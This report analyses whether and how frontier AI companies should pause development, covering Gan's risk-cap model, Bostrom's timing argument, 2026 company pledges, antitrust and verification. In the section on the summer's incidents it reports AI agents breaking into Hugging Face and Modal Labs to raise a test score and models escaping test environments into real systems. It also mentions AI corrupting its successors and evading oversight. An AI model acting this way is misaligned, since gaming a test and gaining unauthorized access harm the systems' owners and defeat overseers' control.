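Companies' own statements are weak evidence that they are safer, because even sincere developers may misjudge themselves. People trying to act responsibly are also likely to disagree about what is safe, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out. Former insiders do not clearly favor one company either. According to The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026), former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all said that these companies do not take safety seriously enough.

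Accident counts can also mislead, because a company that looks hard for failures and publishes them may appear more dangerous than one that does neither. Wray (2026), in *AI companies shouldn’t wait for failure to build safeguards*, cites Stanford's AI Index, which recorded 362 AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, but found that developers report far less about safety benchmarks than about capabilities. Amodei, whose company has the most to gain from a reputation for safety, writes that similar but less severe incidents than OpenAI's worst one of 2026 have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

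Better evidence would come from outsiders who ran the same tests on every company's systems, with the same access. Telling a 10 percent failure rate from a 20 percent one with reasonable confidence takes about 200 independent trials per company. Nobody can run a takeoff that many times, so the trials would have to use weaker systems. But Anthropic itself warns that, until very powerful systems exist, a world in which AI is impossible to control might look like one in which control is easy.

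It would also be informative to see how a company acts under pressure, such as whether it delays a model that fails its safety tests while a rival is releasing one. The evaluators Amodei proposes could check this, because they would examine training processes and safety commitments as well as finished models. They would need similar access to both companies to show that one is safer than the other.

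## What a delay buys

A company that holds back a model while a rival releases one loses time and perhaps first place, but gains a chance to make its AI safer. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what safety research can achieve in that time and how dangerous it is for the company to keep running its current AI.

### When a month of waiting pays

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives a rule for this. A month's delay lowers the total risk if

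share of later danger that the month's research removes × danger still ahead > danger of the month itself

Gan measures danger as a monthly rate and sums it over time. A rate of 0.01 a month totals 0.12 over a year. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−total), or about 11 percent here. A 75 percent chance corresponds to a total of 1.386.

In Gan's main example, a takeoff at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. A month's delay at the start of takeoff therefore removes about 0.11 from the total danger, measured as cumulative hazard, and adds only 0.002, because the first models are not very dangerous. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 72 percent.

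Late in takeoff, after about month 16 of 18, the same delay adds more risk than it removes. Running the current model for another month is by then very dangerous, and little future danger remains for the extra research to reduce.

With the prize of 100 and the catastrophe loss of 500 used earlier, lowering the risk by three percentage points is worth 0.03 × 600 = 18 to a developer. A developer with no rival should therefore wait if it would lose less than 18 from the month's delay. But if the delay lets an equally dangerous rival finish first, the developer gives up the prize and the world still faces a 75 percent risk.

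### Danger per month and danger per step

Gan's model uses two kinds of danger that the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State risk comes from operating an AI model of a given capability, and it builds up for as long as the model runs. Step risk comes from moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capability advances, not on how long the advance takes. Similarly, a mountaineer faces one risk from each day at high altitude and another from each stretch of the climb.

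Suppose running a model adds 1 unit of risk a month (state risk), and each of five steps to stronger models adds 4 (step risk). A developer that takes all five steps in 10 months faces 10 + 20 = 30 units. If it takes 20 months, it faces 20 + 20 = 40, because the delay doubles the state risk but leaves the step risk unchanged. The slower path is safer only if the developer learns enough along the way. For example, if the extra research halves both kinds of risk, the total falls from 40 to 20.

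A delay can therefore make things worse if it produces no useful research. In Gan's example, cutting the compute for capability research enough to delay takeoff by a year raises the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing. By the same reasoning, one advantage of a fast takeoff is that people spend less time living with each dangerous model.

A full pause can have a different effect, because the stock of chips keeps growing while the developer waits. In the same example, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points even if nobody learns anything. After the pause, the developer has more chips and so passes more quickly through the later, more dangerous models. This result assumes that taking a step faster doesn't make it riskier. Many people fear that computing power built up during a pause would instead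 set off a more dangerous takeoff when the pause ended.

### A cap on risk and a limit on delay

Gan models a lab's progress from AI that can replace a company's programmers (the "automated coder") to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months. The lab doubles its compute every six months and normally allocates 45 percent to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety research.

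A regulator promises to cap the monthly danger at a rate of 0.0492 for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed, so that a foreign rival cannot take the lead.

Without any safety research, simply operating the final model would create danger at a rate of 2.82 a month. That is 57 times the cap, so the danger has to halve about 5.84 times. If the lab devotes all its compute to safety, each halving takes about 2.94 months:

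5.84 × 2.94 = 17.2 months

Takeoff would last 18 months without a delay, and the permitted delay adds 12, so the lab has 30 months. It can keep both promises if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. If research is less than 57 percent as productive (17.2 / 30), the lab cannot keep both under any plan.

Raising safety's share of compute from 5 percent to 100 percent, a twentyfold increase, makes a lab learn only 2.7 times as fast. This is because Gan assumes diminishing returns and counts some learning that needs no compute of its own, such as what a lab finds out by watching its models in use.

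### Learning first, and what it costs customers

The 17.2 months is only a minimum, because it assumes the lab spends everything on safety, and such a lab would never build the next model. Gan therefore tests a policy in which the lab spends a year on safety research alone and then develops its models on the original schedule, 12 months late. By then it has four times as much compute, so capability research needs only 12.5 percent of the total instead of 50 percent, and the rest goes to safety.

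Both promises hold under this policy as long as safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as expected. At the expected productivity, the policy leaves a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent for a full-speed takeoff. If research is only 69 percent as productive, the risk under the policy rises to 8 percent, and the risk at full speed would also be higher.

This delay leaves customers with no service for 30 months, so they lose everything they would have received in the first two years and 13 percent of the value over five years. If the regulator is sure that safety research is as productive as expected, a shorter delay is enough. The lab then works only on safety for 7.5 months and afterwards gives customers 39 percent of its compute. Customers lose about half of the two-year value and 4.1 percent of the five-year value, and the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent.

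Even the cheaper version would be very hard for a company to choose alone. Gan measures the service's value to customers rather than the company's revenue, but a developer with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments could hardly stop selling to customers for seven months, let alone 30.

These results also depend on inputs that nobody has measured. As in Gan's model of competing companies, the 18 months, the 75 percent risk and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The project also supplied the one-year limit and the judgement that careful regulation could cut the risk to about 40 percent. Gan treated this regulation as a 12-month pause and calculated the productivity of safety research, 8.3 percent a month, from that reduction in risk. The model is therefore not evidence that a year of safety research would help that much, because Gan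 built that guess into it. Gan chose the remaining inputs, including the compute shares and the growth of computing power.

Others put the risk much lower. Gan cites a 2022 estimate by Samotsvety Forecasting of a 25 percent chance of AI takeover by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gives 5 to 10 percent. If the risk is lower and the regulator tightens the cap in proportion, the required productivity stays the same.

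### Four ways to slow the frontier

The one-year limit comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. Chinese models are only months behind, but the group thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. It proposes four options for the US government:

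- A temporary pause would make companies spend all their compute on serving outside customers. The government could start one with almost no preparation, but companies could still stockpile training data and make their existing models more efficient.
- Compute minimums would reserve, for example, 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research. Companies would have to publish that research, so they would gain little by disguising capability research as safety work.
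- An age limit would let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow a fast takeoff more than a slow one, so people who doubt that a fast takeoff is coming have less reason to object.
- A risk cap would limit each company to, say, a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by independent assessors with the same access as employees.

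The group would start with the simplest option and work towards the risk cap, using either the minimums or the age limit along the way. It prefers the cap because a company could then choose the cheapest way to become safer, such as a less efficient but safer design. But the cap relies most on human judgement, which companies could pressure and a hostile government could abuse. The group admits that 1 percent a month is "enormously high". By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

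Gan compares these options, along with a pause in which the freed research compute goes to safety. Each delays at least one level of capability by 12 months. The table shows the chance of catastrophe, which is 75 percent in both columns without a delay.

| Rule | Safety research as productive as expected | A quarter as productive |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, all compute to customers | 63% | 69% |
| Pause, freed compute to safety | 20% | 54% |
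| Compute minimums | 16% | 60% |
| Age limit on research models | 68% | 87% |
| Risk cap | 65% | over 99% |

How a lab uses a one-year pause matters far more than the delay itself. The remaining risk is 63 percent if the lab's spare compute goes to customers and 20 percent if it goes to safety.

The risk cap does badly partly because of how Gan's lab complies with it. The lab continues at full speed until it reaches the cap and then almost stops, so it spends many months running models that are only just safe enough. A lab that spent the first year on safety could meet the same cap with a 2 percent risk. The AI Futures Project raises the same concern, warning that a cap may encourage companies to keep near-term risk low without doing the long-term research they will need later.

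The ranking also changes if safety research becomes more productive as compute grows. The remaining risk is then 39 percent under the age limit and about 1 percent under the risk cap. Both rules delay the later stages most, so they work well only if safety research is more productive by then.

### The same calculation for faster and slower takeoffs

The following figures are an illustration, not a forecast. They come from rerunning Gan's calculation for takeoffs of 6 and 48 months with every other input unchanged, including the 57-fold reduction, the 17.2 months of safety work and the 12 months of permitted delay. The last two columns show how productive safety research must be, compared with Gan's assumption.

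| Takeoff at full speed | Time available with the delay | Needed for any plan to work | Needed for a year of safety work first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 18 months | 96% | 114% |
| 18 months | 30 months | 57% | 69% |
| 48 months | 60 months | 29% | 35% |

In the 6-month takeoff, safety work takes up nearly all the available time, and the plan to learn first fails even if research is as productive as expected. In the 48-month takeoff, the plan works even if research is about a third as productive as expected.

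The delay also matters more in a fast takeoff. For safety research to be sufficient without it, the research would have to be 2.9 times as productive as expected in the 6-month case, but only 36 percent as productive as expected in the 48-month case. A developer that expects a slow takeoff might therefore do enough safety work without stopping. One that expects a fast takeoff has to do most of its safety work during the delay, even though losing a month could hurt it most in a fast takeoff.

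The illustration understates how productive safety research must be in a slow takeoff. When Gan reran the model with a 36-month takeoff and the same 75 percent risk, the final model had to become about 250 times safer instead of 57. The lab does more safety research in a longer takeoff, so the underlying danger must be greater for the overall risk to stay at 75 percent. Research then had to be at least 50 percent as productive as expected, compared with 36 percent under the simpler method. A slower takeoff still lowers the required productivity, but by less than the illustration suggests.

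### Why Bostrom would accept high risks

Gan measures the harm from delay in lost services, while Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, measures it in deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that superintelligence might cure. Bostrom compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

The simplest version of the argument compares building superintelligence now with never building it. People alive today have an average of about 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they might live another 1,400. Building it then raises their life expectancy if

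(1 − chance of catastrophe) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the size of the benefit. If successful AI would add only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk is 33 percent.

A developer can also wait for safety to improve. In Bostrom's model, a person has about a 2.5 percent chance of dying in each year of delay. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk of catastrophe falls each year by more than the yearly chance of dying multiplied by the launch's chance of success. Suppose the risk is 20 percent and safety research removes a tenth of it each year. A year's delay lowers the risk by about 2 points, and the chance of dying that year and missing a successful launch is slightly smaller, so the best delay is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best delay is more than nine years.

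A delay is unlikely to reduce risk at a constant rate. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once AI is ready to deploy, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help with their work. In one scenario, risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for 3.6 months, then 25 percent a year for another year, and much more slowly after that. The best pause lasts 3.6 months if the starting risk is 5 percent and 1.3 years if it is 20 or 50 percent, in each case ending just as progress slows. Bostrom advises moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully.

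Bostrom thinks a pause has the fewest side effects when the leading developer uses up part of its lead, because such a pause ends automatically when a rival catches up. A government ban could move the work into military projects or to less cooperative countries, or might never end. A pause too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to accept another one when they needed it.

### Replies to Bostrom

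Bostrom's paper considers only the interests of people already alive. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that many people also care about future generations, who would never exist if humanity went extinct. Haggstrom also doubts that ordinary people would accept anything close to these risks in exchange for a very long life. Bostrom does not discuss consent, but Haggstrom argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

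In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic argues that the choice of whose interests to count already determines the answer. Bostrom replies that governments behave more as if they cared about their living citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. The critic answers that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out.

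This objection is strong. If future generations count for much, a few years' delay matters little compared with even a small reduction in extinction risk. Bostrom says that the paper leaves out important considerations and does not by itself support any policy. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* takes a middle position, arguing for trying hard to gain the ability to restrain AI while accepting that the restraints actually available may do more harm than good.

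Bostrom's narrower view may still describe how a self-interested developer thinks. Someone with 20 years left to live has about a 5 percent chance of dying in each year of delay. In the earlier example with a 20 percent risk, that person would want to launch immediately rather than wait eight months.

The prospect of a longer life gives developers little extra reason to race, because a rival's safe AI could cure the same diseases. But it does make a pause by everyone seem worse, because a pause would delay those cures. This could weaken support for an agreement even among developers who don't care who wins.

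### An early pause or a late one

In Gan's main example, a 12-month pause with extra safety research works best at the start of takeoff, when it cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent. This assumes that research is equally productive throughout takeoff and that early discoveries still apply to later models. If productivity instead triples by the end of takeoff and half of the early knowledge becomes useless along the way, the best time to start the pause is around month 9. The risk is then 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the start. In this example, timing matters much less than pausing at all.

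Bostrom and Gan disagree less than they seem to, because takeoff in Gan's account begins with AI that can already replace a company's programmers. A pause at that point would be late by today's standards.

The right moment for a late pause is also easy to miss. In Gan's scenario, capability rises slowly for a year and then sharply, so three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. If a 6-month takeoff followed the same pattern, that stretch would last only one month. A developer would have to recognise the right moment within weeks, using tests that already measure the strongest models poorly.

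### Whether safety research can keep pace

The figures for faster and slower takeoffs are based on safety research going at the same speed in each. But the AI that speeds up capability research might also speed up safety research. Suppose it shortens takeoff from 18 months to 6 and makes safety research three times as fast. The 17.2 months of safety work then takes 5.7, less than a third of the 18 months available. If safety research slows down in the same proportion in a 48-month takeoff, the work takes 46 of the 60 months available, so the fast takeoff is now the easier of the two.

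If capability research becomes three times as fast and takeoff takes 6 months instead of 18, then without a delay, safety research must also become three times as fast for the shorter takeoff to be no harder than the longer one. With a year's delay, safety research needs to become only 1.7 times as fast.

There is some evidence that AI can help with safety research. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems working on their own have found better solutions to one safety research problem than human experts did. Amodei argues that today's models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. The AI Futures Project expects time late in takeoff to be especially valuable, because smarter AI could help with both safety research and governance.

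The main doubt is whether people could trust the results. Chan and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to use AI reliably to oversee other AI, and that recent models have become harder to oversee. The AI Futures Project recommends an age limit on research models partly to postpone the point when AI could corrupt the development of its successors. If people have to check every important result, the checking could limit the pace of the work however quickly the AI works.

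Some protections also depend on things AI cannot speed up much. AI could help design vaccines as well as viruses, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. Chan and colleagues expect defences against cyberattacks, by contrast, to be able to move as fast as the attacks, since both are digital.

Safety research can also speed up capability research. If a fifth of the compute spent on safety also advances capability, Gan finds that a 12-month pause devoted to safety leaves a risk of 26 percent instead of 20 percent. That is still far below 75 percent, so the overlap weakens the case for such a pause but doesn't eliminate it.

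The prospect of automating safety research can give developers a reason to pause now or to pause later. If today's models can already do useful safety research, each month of delay is worth more, because developers can use them for that research before building stronger ones. If only stronger models will be useful, developers have a reason to build those first and pause afterwards. They can repeat this second argument at every stage of takeoff, because the next model will probably be a better safety researcher than the current one.

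## What AI companies said and did in 2026

A developer will never pause if it always wants to build one more model first. In June 2026, Anthropic described the conditions under which it would pause.

### An offer with conditions

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. The company expected to slow or pause its own development if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Nobody could verify this yet, so the offer did not immediately require Anthropic to do anything. News coverage made Anthropic's position sound stronger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, described the company as urging an industrywide pause.

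The post described three possible futures: progress stalls, AI does most of the research while people choose its direction, or AI builds its own successors without people. Anthropic thought the first was unlikely and the second was the most likely at present. It was least sure how safety would turn out in the third, where rare faults in today's models could compound from one generation to the next.

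In the background section's terms, Anthropic described itself as a player in a stag hunt, willing to hold back if it could be sure the others would too. It was less confident that the others saw the situation this way. It called the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because a company that carried on while the rest paused could take the lead. It also thought a pause by one company would achieve much less than a joint one, since it would only change which company was in front. The states in Tan's model compare leading and following in much the same way.

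Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported that OpenAI had said in December 2025 that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers did not share information about it. Six days after Anthropic's post that summer, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted the government to have the power to stop dangerous models.

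### The summer's incidents and the September calls

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios reports that Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later said on a podcast that companies might have to pace development so society had time to prepare for each new level of capability.

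Anthropic and OpenAI announced within about a week of each other that their models had escaped from testing environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Both paused some evaluations while they added monitoring, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

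Coxon is a more credible witness than most because he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he accused that company too. In an interview with Mills (2026) for *Scoop*, he was more measured than in his posts. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would come next, since a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He also said that paranoia about OpenAI and China sometimes felt excessive and helped people justify pushing ahead. If he is right, some of the racing comes from an exaggerated belief that rivals will go ahead whatever happens, and in a stag hunt that belief is enough to keep everyone racing.

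Four days after the resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei thought a swarm of agents with similar aims and greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

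Faster progress leaves less time for safety research, while the incident suggests that the chance of losing control is higher than people had assumed. Either could make a developer more careful, but wouldn't reduce what it could gain by accepting the risk.

Amodei had not supported earlier proposals for a pause. He argues that developers could have done little with extra time in 2023, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack. Today's models show what goes wrong, he says, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His position is close to that of Bostrom, who also wants a late pause, although Amodei wants companies to keep training models throughout.

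His plan had three steps:

1. Frontier companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first, which requires a company to give up some secrecy but doesn't slow anything down. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would let companies do the safety work without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead, so he was proposing to lower the risk without reducing the reward.

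OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responded the same day, saying that the company would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). A day later he added that putting more weight on safety would have a cost but would be worth it (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*, 2026).

On September 14, Altman wrote that the industry's older safety frameworks had focused mainly on the release of finished models and did not cover what happened during development. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, reports that OpenAI now writes "explicit safety cases", arguments that a step is safe enough to take, before any training run it expects to raise capability significantly. This matters because takeoff could happen entirely inside a company before it released anything, although a company that writes its own safety case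 also decides whether the case is good enough.

OpenAI at least partly kept its promise on evaluators. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), it announced agreements with four organizations, including METR. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

### What Anthropic did in November

On November 30, Amodei published a second essay, with measures that for the first time delayed Anthropic's own work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the main ones. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. If it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then, it will wait longer. It will also wait 14 days after training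 any model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to improve later ones.

At the same time, the company stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had improved the filters that detect misuse, and moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to safety and security. More than 100 others are now following them, including some of the most senior people in capability research, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei says the delay has also helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems.

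If these steps slowed a takeoff by six weeks, a company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of that lead. Amodei points out that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The effect of the waiting period depends on how fast the feedback loop is already running. The table compares today's training runs, which take about three months, with the two-week runs that the fastest takeoffs would need. It assumes that each model's waiting period has to end before work on the next model begins.

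| Waiting period | Time per generation if training takes 3 months | Time per generation if training takes 2 weeks | Generations per year in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 days | 14 days | 26 |
| 14 days | 105 days | 28 days | 13 |
| 60 days | 151 days | 74 days | 5 |
| 90 days | 181 days | 104 days | 3.5 |

At today's speed, a 14-day wait lengthens each generation by about 15 percent. If training took only two weeks, the same wait would halve the pace. A fixed wait therefore slows development only slightly now but would slow it more as takeoff gets faster, much like the minimum generation time in Ord's analysis. The wait also leaves gaps, because researchers can keep using the previous model and can improve the software around a model without training a new one. Anthropic itself decides which models advance the frontier.

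The last two rows show the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends. Anthropic adopted a wait between a sixth and a quarter as long as its chief executive thinks appropriate. The Straits Times attributes the gap to the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep pace in the race. Amodei calls Anthropic's wait an experiment and says it may grow. Companies rarely publish both the wait they chose and the longer one they recommend.

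### Signs that the race went on

The companies kept building stronger models despite all this. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 was Claude Opus 4.5, and by its June post it had added Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Constantin notes that shortly before the November essay, the company said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. It responded by slowing the next step, and it kept using AI for research.

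Google DeepMind took a different tone. The day before Amodei's second essay, it credited self-improvement for a leap in the abilities of its Gemini models. Publicizing the feedback loop at that moment suggests that the company was not trying to calm its rivals.

Spending also grew. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public on November 19, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. It has committed to spend far more than that on computing power and needs revenue from new models to pay for it, so a long delay would be expensive.

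New companies have also formed around AI self-improvement. Ricursive Intelligence, which two former Google researchers founded in 2025, aims to have AI design the chips that train better AI. It raised $300 million in January 2026. If chip design sped up enough, that would ease one of the constraints that make a slower takeoff plausible.

The companies' safety frameworks, which set out precautions for each level of capability, have long allowed for the possibility that competitors will do less. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind warned that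 its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 gave the reason most openly. It said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without proper ones, because the extra risk from doing so would be small. This is the background section's argument about a developer's own contribution to risk. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, separating what it would do by itself from what it recommended for the whole industry. It argued that if one careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

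Such clauses do not have to make things worse. A developer could use a public clause to warn rivals that a breach will end everyone's restraint, as in the repeated game of Abraham and colleagues. But this deters only rivals with something to lose from a faster race. A newcomer with no lead, or a developer that never agreed to anything, could trigger everyone's clauses at once. The OpenAI clause also depends on a release, and a rival could be far into a takeoff before it released anything.

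### Why the companies called for restraint

There are at least four explanations for these calls, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The companies came to fear a fast takeoff | Measures aimed at AI's use in research, and more restraint as automation advances |
| They want to bind competitors | Demands for rules that hurt rivals more than the company proposing them, and few sacrifices made alone |
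| They want good publicity | Cheap and visible promises, timed to suit share sales or elections |
| They are reacting to incidents | Better security and monitoring soon after each incident, and less interest once memories fade |

Incidents explain the timing best. Altman began to talk about pacing after the breach that shook him, and Amodei gave the same breach as one of his two reasons. Many of the November measures, such as the security fixes and the transfer of staff, also fit this explanation. But Amodei says that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay to the next model. And the two-week wait before a model can help with research would not have prevented the agents' break-ins in July, so it makes sense mainly as a precaution against self-improvement.

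The fear of takeoff also predates the incidents. Anthropic's June post, published before the summer's breaches became public, already proposed verified slowdowns. But the explanation does not account for how small the measures were. Someone who seriously feared a takeoff of months and could act freely would presumably choose 60 days over 14.

A company's motive for wanting to bind competitors is harder to judge, because honest and self-serving companies would ask for many of the same laws. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggests that a firm can sincerely want rules that bind everyone. The content of the proposed rules is better evidence of motive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) lists five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The first three impose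 fixed costs, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. The last two most constrain whichever company has the strongest models, often Anthropic itself. A company that only wanted to hobble its competitors would have proposed just the first three. But this evidence is not decisive, because a speed limit can also suit a leader that would rather keep a modest lead than risk losing it.

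Publicity surely played some part, since warning that a product may be powerful enough to end the world also advertises it. When Anthropic published its June post, investors valued the company at almost a trillion dollars and it was preparing to sell shares. Coxon insisted that employees' fears were "not a marketing stunt", and he had given up money to say so.

The November essay is harder to explain as an attempt to help the share sale, since it came 11 days after the sale ended. It also announced a delay to investors just after the share price had dipped below what they had paid. Investors seem not to have minded, since the shares were up about 8 percent in early trading that day, though one morning's prices are weak evidence. OpenAI, meanwhile, ruled out going public in 2026, citing safety concerns. *OpenAI’s 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026) observes that this gave Anthropic more room for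 its own sale. If OpenAI had wanted only good publicity, it would more likely have issued a statement and gone ahead with its sale.

The most plausible account combines these explanations. A real fear of fast takeoff shaped what the companies proposed, the incidents determined when they proposed it, and competition kept the steps they took alone much weaker than the ones they asked everyone to take. The explanations will be easier to tell apart in 2027. If Anthropic lengthens its wait while a rival pulls ahead, fear is the better explanation. If the wait stays at 14 days or disappears once a competitor releases a stronger model, the other three will look better.

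Amodei still rejects a full pause on AI, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that its benefits are so great. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He says a company sets a better example when it leads, but concedes that leading "also accelerates the field".

### Whether companies may agree to slow down

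Even companies that all want to slow down may break the law by agreeing to do so. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Two companies that promise each other to delay better products look like a cartel at first glance. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, raised the problem within weeks of Anthropic's June post. Amodei asked the government for an antitrust waiver in September, while Altman said OpenAI did not need one to begin.

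On September 18, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had in effect already agreed to slow down. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's request for a waiver and Altman's reply that OpenAI would not wait for one.

Whatever the courts decide, the suit makes it harder for developers in a stag hunt to cooperate. Each needs to convince the others that it will hold back, and the natural way is to say so publicly and welcome the others' promises. The plaintiffs use such statements as evidence of a conspiracy. A company can still slow down alone with little legal risk, but under most of the models this seems to do the least good.

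An antitrust waiver would remove the danger but might create others, because companies allowed to discuss how fast to improve their products could find it easy to discuss prices too. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that set the pace directly would avoid the problem because the companies would not need to make an agreement.

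AI legislation has largely stalled in Congress, and President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Democrats, who take control of both chambers in January 2027, are more interested in regulation but may meet resistance from the White House.

In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compared three proposals for regulating frontier AI. All three would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, but they treat the speed of development very differently:

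- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, contains no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make companies get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, so far only a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Only the last of these could slow a takeoff that happened inside a company. But most of its measures would begin 18 months after it became law, which is as long as the whole takeoff in Gan's main example. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants any federal law to serve mainly as a minimum standard, so that states can go further in most areas. States can usually act sooner than Congress, but they cannot bind a developer in another country.

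### Verification and Chinese developers

Anthropic expects a slowdown in AI to be harder to check than a limit on missiles, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and uses chips that have many other purposes. Countries have built inspection systems before, including for the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles, but the methods and trust behind those systems took decades to develop. An agreement on AI would also have to specify what starts a pause, what ends it, and who settles disputes.

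Embedded evaluators avoid part of this difficulty, because someone who works inside a company can see what its chips are doing. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff this kind of access. METR's separate assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks, so useful evidence can arrive within a few months, which is fast for arms control but slow if a takeoff lasts half a year.

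No comparable inspectors work inside Chinese companies. Coordination with China is the last of Amodei's three steps, and he expects parts of the plan to be much harder to achieve than others. He welcomes a hotline that the White House set up with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can keep an accident from becoming a crisis, but it does not show whether either side has slowed down.

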